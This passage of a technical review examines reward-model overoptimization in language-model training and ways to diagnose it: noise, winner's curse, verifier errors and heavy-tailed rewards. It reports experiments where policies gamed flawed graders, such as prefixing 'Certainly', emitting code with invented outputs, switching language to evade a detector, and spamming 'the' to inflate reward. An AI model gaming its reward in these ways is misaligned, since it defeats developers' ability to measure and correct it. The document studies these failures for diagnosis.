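Some training methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. As a stand-in for the true reward, it used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

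This win rate also rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak constraints, the policy often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. But a quadratic function of d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data cannot show which of the two is right. Neither can hold at arbitrarily large KL, since both eventually fall without limit and a win rate cannot drop below zero.

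The similar curve is surprising because the cause seems to be different. In RLHF, the reward model can overrate outputs unlike those it was trained on, but in DPO nothing scores new outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the curve to the training objective, which does too little to constrain answers outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The objective then only requires the first two answers to be equally likely. A policy can satisfy it by splitting evenly between them, or by almost always giving the third answer, which is in neither comparison, and the other two equally rarely.

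This failure still involves unfamiliar outputs, so it is related to the extreme-value kind. The same formula fits even though there is no separate reward model whose robustness β could measure.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less decline, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. They could not find a clean formula for this effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

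√min(log M, K)

This result comes from a simple model in which every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer learns about the rewards only through M comparisons. Two separate limits then apply.

The first limit on the gain comes from the KL divergence, K. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain can therefore grow no faster than √K, which would explain why the curves of Gao and colleagues start out roughly proportional to d, their symbol for √K.

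The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. About 2pM of those answers are relevant to a given prompt, where p stands for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. Even a perfect method can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). If pM is 10,000, this limit is about 4.5σ, and KL beyond about 9.9 nats does not raise it. Doubling the data from there raises the limit by only 3.4%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows p.

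To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they found the value of n that gave the highest average gold score and recorded the gain there. They then compared four ways this gain might grow with M. The table gives the share of variation each explained (R²) for the smallest proxy when the labels followed the gold score exactly.

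| Peak gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish between the two forms for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may reflect a wider variety of prompts as much as a larger number of comparisons. They did not train any policies, and tested only best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers by their proxy scores.

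The noisy labels differed from the exact ones in about a third of the comparisons, yet the √(log M) formula still explained around 95% of the variation. How the peak grows with data therefore can't be used to tell whether the labels were noisy.

The theory also predicts a plateau rather than a decline. If the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, the average proxy score of whatever the policy selects equals its average true reward. More optimization then never lowers true reward, and only stops raising it once the information in the comparisons is used up. This fits the suggestion in *Embedded Agency* that noise-driven failure is the easiest kind to correct, because Bayes's rule can account for the noise. If true reward declines, the proxy must be rating some answers higher than the data justify, which a limited supply of comparisons can't explain by itself.

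### What the shape can rule out

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves: true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy's imperfection alone does not determine which curve will occur. The shape of the curve can still rule out some explanations for overoptimization.

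| True reward under more optimization | Hard to reconcile with | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy | Errors that already outweigh the gains | Noise, a harmless non-causal feature, or a peak that lies further on |
| Levels off | Independent normal noise, unless true reward has reached its maximum | Frequent large errors, a harmless non-causal feature, or too little data |
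| Rises, then falls | Independent normal noise alone | Extreme-value failure, noise that depends on quality, a costly non-causal feature, or deliberate exploitation |
| Falls from the start | A proxy that ranks the base policy's answers well | A proxy that already prefers worse answers, for any reason |

A decline in true reward is the most informative of these results because it rules out the simplest kind of noise. To detect it, developers must optimize past the peak and have a trusted score that does not share the proxy's errors. In synthetic studies, the gold model is also a reward model. Any mistake it shares with the proxy counts as true reward, so the measured peak may come later than it would with careful human judgments. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between what annotators choose and what people want.

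The curve of true reward is least helpful for identifying adversarial behaviour. Gao and colleagues suggested that such behaviour might cause an abrupt break in the trend, so a sudden drop in true reward would be a reason to look for deliberate exploitation. But a policy that found a loophole by trial and error could produce the same drop, and a policy that exploited its grader a little more at each stage of training could produce a smooth curve that fits the formulas.

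## Testing whether the error is random noise

A fall in true reward rules out the simplest kind of noise, but a steady rise does not prove that noise is the only problem. A more direct test is to score the same outputs again, because random errors do not repeat. Another is to track a verifier's error rates during training, because its random errors do not become more or less common as the policy learns.

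### What pure noise predicts

In Garrabrant's model of noise, the proxy reward U is the true reward V plus an independent error X. The best straight-line prediction of V from U has a slope equal to the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because V and X are independent, that covariance is simply Var(V), so

slope = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Suppose true reward has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. The slope is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy have a true reward 1.6 points above the mean on average, and answers that score 4 points above have a true reward 3.2 points above. The proxy overstates true reward by 0.4 points in the first case and 0.8 in the second, but true reward still rises. More noise flattens the slope but can't make it negative, so a decline in true reward contradicts the model.

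If true reward is normally distributed, the formula is exact for normal noise and, as Gao and colleagues prove, approximately right for noise confined to a narrow range. It can fail if very large errors are common or if the size of the error depends on the answer's quality. It also assumes that optimization does not change how good the answers with a given score are. Best-of-n meets this condition because it selects by score alone. Reinforcement learning may not, since it can teach the policy new answers that reach the same score with a lower true reward. A decline in true reward under best-of-n is therefore better evidence against simple noise than a decline during reinforcement learning.

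The slope is hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural unit. Doubling every score halves the slope without changing which answer wins. A correlation doesn't depend on the unit, and in the noise model the slope equals the square of the correlation between U and V. If the errors of the judge that Landesberg tested had been pure noise, its correlations of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts would correspond to slopes of about 0.22 and 0.07. A developer who relied on the overall correlation would then expect about three times the actual improvement per point of score when choosing between answers to the same prompt.

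### Scoring the selected outputs again

One can test for noise without knowing the true reward by scoring the selected outputs a second time with new, independent errors. In the example above, answers that first scored 2 would average 1.6 the second time, because the random errors that raised their first scores would not repeat. If they had scored 2 because the grader gives long answers higher scores, they would score 2 again.

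How to get a second score depends on the proxy. If the proxy is a judge that samples its verdicts, developers can run it again. If it is an average over test questions, they need new questions. A reward model returns the same number every time, so they would have to train a second one on newly collected comparisons. The drop from the first model's score to the second's then estimates the error caused by chance in the first set of labels. Any remaining gap between the second model's score and a trusted score suggests errors that both models share.

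More evaluation data should also shrink a gap caused by noise. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance of the noise by n. If 16 measurements leave a noise variance of 0.25, then 64 leave 0.0625 and 256 leave about 0.016. For answers with a proxy score of 2, the overstatement falls from 0.4 to 0.12 and then to 0.03. Repeating the measurements would not remove an error caused by a grader's preference for long answers.

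### The winner's curse

In statistics, the "winner's curse" is the tendency of the best-scoring candidate to have been lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied it in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a selection test, which used the same small set of questions in every round. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The loops never changed the model's weights, so these were not reinforcement learning runs, but they clearly show the effect of selecting on a noisy score.

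For a single round with K candidates, normally distributed quality and independent errors, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of

(1 − slope) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. With variances of 1 and 0.25, the overstatement is 0.23 for the best of 4 candidates and 0.40 for the best of 16.

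Hu and Tang preregistered the design and hypotheses of their main experiment. They used three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). They gave the model examples of its mistakes to help it write new instructions. These examples came from a separate set of questions, so the model could not tailor the instructions to the selection questions. The table shows how far the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over eight runs.

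| Model and task | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The gap shrank in every setting, as expected if the error is noise. The reduction from 16 to 256 questions was statistically significant in three settings and fell just short on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The same pattern appeared when a 14B model wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model. The gap also shrank at about the expected rate. According to the formula, four times as many questions should halve the gap when noise dominates and quarter it when real differences between candidates dominate. Six of the eight steps in the table are within or very close to this range, although the formula describes one round and these loops ran for 20.

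A smaller gap did not always mean a better result. On TREC, using 256 questions instead of 16 raised the 1.5B model's held-out improvement from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but on GSM8K it made no clear difference. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised their selection score by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so nearly all the apparent progress was luck. Hu and Tang found a similar problem in GEPA, an existing tool for optimizing prompts. With 16 validation questions, its own scores improved by 18.8 points on Banking77, but held-out accuracy improved by only 1.2.

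Hu and Tang also prove that noise alone can make performance fall over repeated rounds. Suppose every proposed rewrite of the instructions lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the loop tests each one on a few new questions. Occasionally a rewrite scores better by luck, so the loop adopts it and logs a gain even though accuracy has dropped. The slope formula still holds, because it compares the candidates with one another. The selected rewrite is no worse than the average rewrite, but the average rewrite is worse than the current instructions. A decline therefore rules out simple noise when developers select from a fixed pool of answers, as in best-of-n, but not when they keep building on earlier selections.

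The conditions for such a decline were partly present in these loops, since in most settings fewer than a quarter of the rewrites after the first round were improvements. Early runs on Banking77 seemed to lose accuracy, but the preregistered runs did not reproduce the loss. This may be partly because the loops reused their selection questions. A version that scored well on those questions by luck is hard to beat on them, so the loop rejects many harmful rewrites.

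Rescoring took little compute in this setting. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions. In 151 runs with 16 selection questions, rescoring removed the average bias in the reported improvement and cut its root-mean-square error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error was almost as large as the average true improvement of 6.2 points, so 64 questions are too few to judge a single run. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting improvements of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

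### Random errors in a verifier

A verifier that passes or fails each output needs a different model of noise. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive one for GRPO. They summarize the verifier by

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. If errors are random, the average reward is this rate for correct outputs and the false-positive rate for wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the reward that correct and wrong outputs have in common and leaves the difference between the two rates, J. GRPO then divides J by the standard deviation of the rewards.

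For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.49, so the signal in favour of correct answers is 0.6/0.49 ≈ 1.22. A perfect verifier would give 1/0.5 = 2. At this point the policy still learns in the right direction, but at about 61% of the speed it would with a perfect verifier.

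In this model, with any positive J the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect verifier, and noise only slows it down. If J is zero, the policy drifts without learning, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training a 3B model on Python tasks with artificial noise. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

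Real training runs are finite, so slower learning can look like a permanent loss of accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in Rad and colleagues' runs with J = 0.3, final scores were 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. J alone therefore does not determine how much noise lowers the final score. With a KL penalty, the policy may settle below full accuracy however long it trains.

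Models also differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate. In experiments described in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. A collapse therefore doesn't prove that the verifier's errors were systematic.

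### When the policy can learn to trigger the error

In Rad and colleagues' formula, errors depend only on whether an output is correct. Egashira and colleagues tested errors that also depend on something the policy can control. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and built a different error into the verifier for each run. Both main models initially got about 20% of answers right. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after 500 training steps.

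| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
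| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after random rejections. Rejecting a particular format did little harm, because the policy could learn to avoid it. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them, yet accuracy eventually improved. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

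Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer passed, there was almost no difference in reward to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write code followed by an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic, so accuracy collapsed.

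The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers, so that J was close to 1. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, though all the experiments used one arithmetic task and artificial errors.

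The harmful errors were revealed by a false-positive rate that rose during training. However, this rate can also rise without the policy learning an exploit. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers to easy problems and 40% of wrong answers to hard ones, and the policy's wrong answers are evenly split between the two. The overall rate is 25%, but it rises to 40% once the policy has solved the easy problems. Developers should therefore compare rates on the same tasks over time. They also need enough wrong answers to estimate the rate precisely. If a policy is right 85% of the time, a batch of 256 outputs contains only about 38 wrong ones, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a rate of 25%.

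A steady false-positive rate does not prove that errors are random either, because a policy may fail to exploit a systematic error. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the flaw only delayed training, apparently because the policy found it hard to hit the range. An error triggered by the word "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote the word during training. When that error occurred only half the time the word appeared, the policies did not exploit it.

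### Errors that repeat without spreading

The errors in the MBPP test suites, for example, are systematic but behave much like noise. If a wrong program passes a task's tests once, it passes them every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a preregistered experiment on whether training exploits such errors. In one group of runs, programs were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, they were rewarded for passing the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the 1.5B coding model, the 250 training tasks and the 400 training steps.

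The weaker tests inflated training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out tasks the policies trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5. This is reassuring, but both groups gained less than 3 points over the base model, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be more than a quarter of the gain.

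The false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. They were much more common on the tasks that the check of base-model samples had flagged, where 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. About half of the false positives were genuinely wrong programs.

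An exploratory comparison suggests that training did not create these mistakes. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, programs from untrained base models that passed the weak tests gave the same wrong output at least as often as programs from trained models. The policy also did not settle on one trick, since all 55 programs confirmed to be wrong on the task with the most persistent errors were different. In two other model families, later false positives again closely matched the initial check. They also did not grow over runs of 800 steps, although for one family the test would probably have missed a rise of about 4 percentage points.

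GRPO's comparisons help explain why. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong one. In 12% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only wrong programs earned the reward. The errors were also specific to each task, whereas in Egashira and colleagues' experiments one word earned a reward on every problem, which probably made it much easier to learn. This experiment cannot rule out that larger models working on longer tasks could find habits that exploit weak tests more generally.

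Some grader errors repeat without the policy learning to trigger them, so they are neither random noise nor exploitation. Rerunning the grader on the same outputs helps show whether its errors repeat, and tracking its false-positive rate during training helps show whether the policy is learning to trigger them.

| Same output graded again | False-positive rate on the same tasks | Most likely explanation |
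|---|---|---|
| Verdict varies | Steady | Random noise |
| Verdict repeats | Steady | A systematic error that the policy is not exploiting, as with the MBPP tests |
| Verdict repeats | Rises | A systematic error that the policy is learning to trigger, as with "Certainly" and "python" |
| Verdict varies | Rises | An error that some outputs trigger more often than others, though not every time |

Rerunning the grader is not enough to find the errors in the second row, because a wrong program that passed the tests will pass them again. Developers need different tests, and they should also run them on tasks outside the training set. In the MBPP experiment, different tests on the training tasks revealed that the reward was inflated, but only the held-out tasks showed that the inflation had done little harm to the policy.

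## Testing whether the failure comes from extreme values

Extreme-value failure covers two problems that need different tests. First, a proxy may occasionally make enormous errors, so that a few outputs with huge scores dominate the average, even if the base policy could already have produced those outputs. Developers can look for such errors by examining how scores are distributed over the base policy's outputs. Second, a proxy may be accurate on outputs like its training data but inaccurate on others, so that it fails once training has moved the policy away from that data. To test for this, developers need new labels for the trained policy's outputs.

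### How rare, huge errors get past a KL penalty

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. For example, a distribution in which that probability falls as 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy as small as one likes.

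Suppose the base policy's outputs score above some high threshold t with probability p. Now take a policy that behaves like the base policy, except that it produces outputs scoring above t with probability c/t. These outputs add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average score, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

KL ≈ (c/t) × log((c/t)/p)

Raising t shrinks c/t and also shrinks p, which makes the logarithm grow. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero while the gain in score stays at c or more.

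For example, let p = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy draws 1% of its answers from a region that the base policy reaches once in a billion answers, and its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, raising the average by 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

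True reward hardly changes, because the new policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time. At 0.0003 nats, a normally distributed true reward can rise by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together.

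They did produce something similar on purpose by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The score without the added error served as the true reward, and the KL penalty was adjusted automatically toward a target KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the policy wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Capping the rewards would have prevented this.

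If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, selecting for high scores still selects for quality. Suppose quality and error are both normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point, and they add up to a score of 10. The most likely split is 5 points of quality and 5 of error, which is about 70 billion times more likely than average quality with an error of 10. Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed instead, exceeding x with probability 1/x³. The error exceeds 10 with probability 0.001, whereas quality and error both exceed 5 with a probability of about two in a billion. Nearly all of the highest-scoring answers would then be ordinary answers with huge errors.

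Kwa and colleagues simulated this using best-of-n, with n up to 65,536 and 100 trials per value. They drew quality and error independently, mostly with a standard deviation of 2 for quality and 1 for error, which gives a correlation of about 0.89 between proxy and true reward. With normally distributed errors, the selected answer's quality kept rising as n grew. With three moderately heavy-tailed error distributions, each paired with two distributions of quality, it rose and then fell in all six combinations. The decline began at around 100 or 1,000 answers in five of them and near the end of the range in the sixth. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, quality never rose noticeably above that of a random answer. A high correlation on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will perform well under strong selection.

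### Measuring the tail

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They had no true reward to subtract from the models' scores, so they measured the tails of the scores rather than those of the errors. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed, but do not prove it.

They used two standard tools. A *quantile plot* compares the sorted scores with those expected from a reference distribution, such as the normal or the exponential. The points form a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape, and curve upwards at the top if the scores have a heavier upper tail. The *Hill estimator* takes the k largest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate stays roughly constant as k varies,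 at about 0.33 for a tail that falls as 1/x³.

| Outputs | Reward model | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Pythia 1.4B | Approximately normal |
| 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Starling 7B-alpha | Ambiguous, heavier-tailed than normal |
| 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat | Starling 7B-alpha | Approximately normal |

On the ambiguous set, the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the text from Llama, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than one that generates random tokens. The Hill estimator is also hard to apply to reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary and adding a constant to every score changes the estimate.

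A sample of 16,000 outputs is unlikely to include any much rarer than one in 16,000, but best-of-n can select rarer ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an adversarial search, which repeatedly swapped tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found was so improbable that giving it as 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Best-of-n would raise it far more at the same KL divergence. These reward models did not seem to allow the high reward at low KL divergence that the theorem describes, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

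More recent evidence suggests that whether rewards look heavy-tailed depends on which policy's outputs are measured. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often still look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they also trained a policy to attack a 2025 reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which received the policy's tokens directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacking policy's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the policy moved further from the base policy, its score from the attacked model kept rising, while its score from another reward model rose and then fell.

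The attack shows that optimization can create a heavy tail that was not visible beforehand. It does not confirm the mechanism in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which depends on the tail of the base policy's scores. Measuring the tail before training therefore helps developers judge whether a KL penalty has an obvious loophole, but they need to measure it again during the run.

The tail also depends on how the scores are scaled. Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 1 stays at 1 but a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of answers does not change, so best-of-n would choose the same answers. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the reward. When they trained on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model now rose and then collapsed during training.

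Developers can test whether extreme values cause the failure in reinforcement learning by compressing the highest proxy scores without changing their order, then repeating the run. If true reward no longer falls at the same KL divergence, the size of rare scores was probably the problem. If it still falls, the proxy is probably ranking bad answers above good ones, which no order-preserving change can fix.

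### When stronger selection becomes harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish useless from harmful optimization by the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring outputs. This correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter under the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, but becomes negative under the *strong* form, so the very highest scorers tend to be worse than those just below them.

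The correlation can turn negative even if the error is independent of the goal. Suppose the goal G lies between 0 and 1, and the probability density of the error falls as 1/x⁵. An error known to exceed x then exceeds it by x/3 on average. Among outputs that score at least 10, one with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10, so its expected score is 10 + 10/3 ≈ 13.3. One with G = 1 needs an error of only 9, so its expected score is 10 + 9/3 = 13. The worse output has the higher expected score because it needs a larger error to reach 10, and the average excess grows with the error needed.

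The overall correlation between proxy and goal is a poor predictor of this. With power-law errors and a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. With normal errors and the same 0.99 correlation, proxy and goal stay clearly correlated until one selects roughly the best answer in 50 billion.

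Among top scorers, the correlation between the proxy and the goal can approach zero even while the goal keeps improving, as happens with normal errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case *benign* and redefine the weak and strong forms by the average value of the goal. The weak form keeps that average below its maximum, and the strong form drives it to its minimum. These definitions are more useful for diagnosis because developers care more about the quality of the selected outputs than about how well the proxy ranks them.

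Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. If both are normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope is 0.8 if the errors are independent. A covariance of 0.3 lowers it to about 0.70, and a covariance of −0.3 raises it to about 1.08, so that true reward rises faster than the proxy. The slope can turn negative only if the error varies more than the goal, for example if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. True reward would then fall from the start, so a negative slope does not explain a curve that rises first.

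When errors have heavy tails, the failure can be much worse if the errors also depend on output quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality, but worse outputs have heavier-tailed errors. Strong enough selection then makes the average goal fall without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, worse outputs tend to have larger errors, and the average goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the selection threshold and b is larger for lighter tails. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 if b = 3 and by 16 if b = 5, so the average goal falls faster when the tail is lighter.

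The overall heaviness of the tail is therefore not enough to predict how harmful optimization will be. Developers who have a trusted score should estimate the proxy's errors separately for good, middling and bad outputs. The most worrying pattern is large positive errors concentrated among bad outputs.

### Testing for unfamiliar outputs

If unfamiliar outputs are the problem, the proxy should become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. One test is to sort outputs into bands by proxy score and compare the average trusted score in each band with the straight line expected from noise. If the averages bend away from that line at high scores, that is evidence against simple noise. This test is safer than checking how well the proxy ranks the outputs within each band, because ordinary noise also makes the ranking worse among top scorers, as the benign case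 shows.

Sorting outputs by distance from the base policy tests the explanation more directly. Developers can take outputs with the same proxy score from several checkpoints and see whether the trusted score falls from one checkpoint to the next. They can also sort individual outputs by their probability under the base policy. Long answers are improbable just because they contain many tokens, so this comparison should use answers of similar length.

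For a reward model trained on comparisons, pairs of answers offer a further check. The standard model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in score into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of second − score of first))

When one answer scores 2 points higher than another, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. If they do near the base policy but prefer it only 60% of the time further away, the reward model is overconfident on the outputs that training now produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* cites earlier work that found this kind of poor calibration at high rewards and attributed it to a shortage of high-scoring training data.

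The same study compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide a mismatch among the highest rewards. The researchers put both sets of scores on a common scale and measured the difference between the distributions every 300 training steps. The difference shrank at first, as the policy's outputs became more like those in the reward model's training data, and then grew again at high KL divergence. It grew fastest in the first round, before the reward model had been trained on any outputs from an optimized policy. One would expect this pattern if the reward model were less reliable on outputs unlike its training data.

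However, distance and optimization increase together in a normal run, so a proxy may look inaccurate far from the base policy either because the outputs are unfamiliar or because the policy has found a specific feature that the proxy overrates. Developers can separate these causes by scoring outputs that are equally far from the base policy but were not optimized against this proxy, such as those of a policy trained for another purpose. If the proxy also misjudges these, unfamiliarity alone is enough to cause errors. Kwa and colleagues' random token sequences are an extreme example, about as unfamiliar as text can be, yet the reward models gave them no enormous scores. Unfamiliarity alone does not earn an output a high reward, so the policy still has to find the particular unfamiliar outputs that the proxy overrates.

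### Relabelling outputs and retraining

In the other main test, developers collect new labels for the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. If the old reward model failed because it had not been trained on such outputs, true reward should start to improve again.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), to predict how much this would help. Recall that d is the square root of KL divergence and that they attribute the β term mostly to extreme-value failure. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. A single round covers a distance of d/k and gains

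(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k)(α − β log d + β log k)

Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score and leaves the α term, and with it any effect of noise, unchanged.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at a distance of about 2.7, with a gain of 1.36 standard deviations. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add another 1.88 standard deviations. The peak would move from a distance of about 2.7 (7.4 nats) to about 10.9 (118 nats), and the gain there would be four times as large.

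Such a large benefit is hard to believe. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also relies on the formula at short distances, where the formula's slope is unrealistically steep, and adding rounds shortens the distance each one covers. Gao and colleagues accept that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes four rounds of retraining in a simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxies had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. After four rounds, each starting again from the base policy, the gold score stayed positive even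 at high KL divergence.

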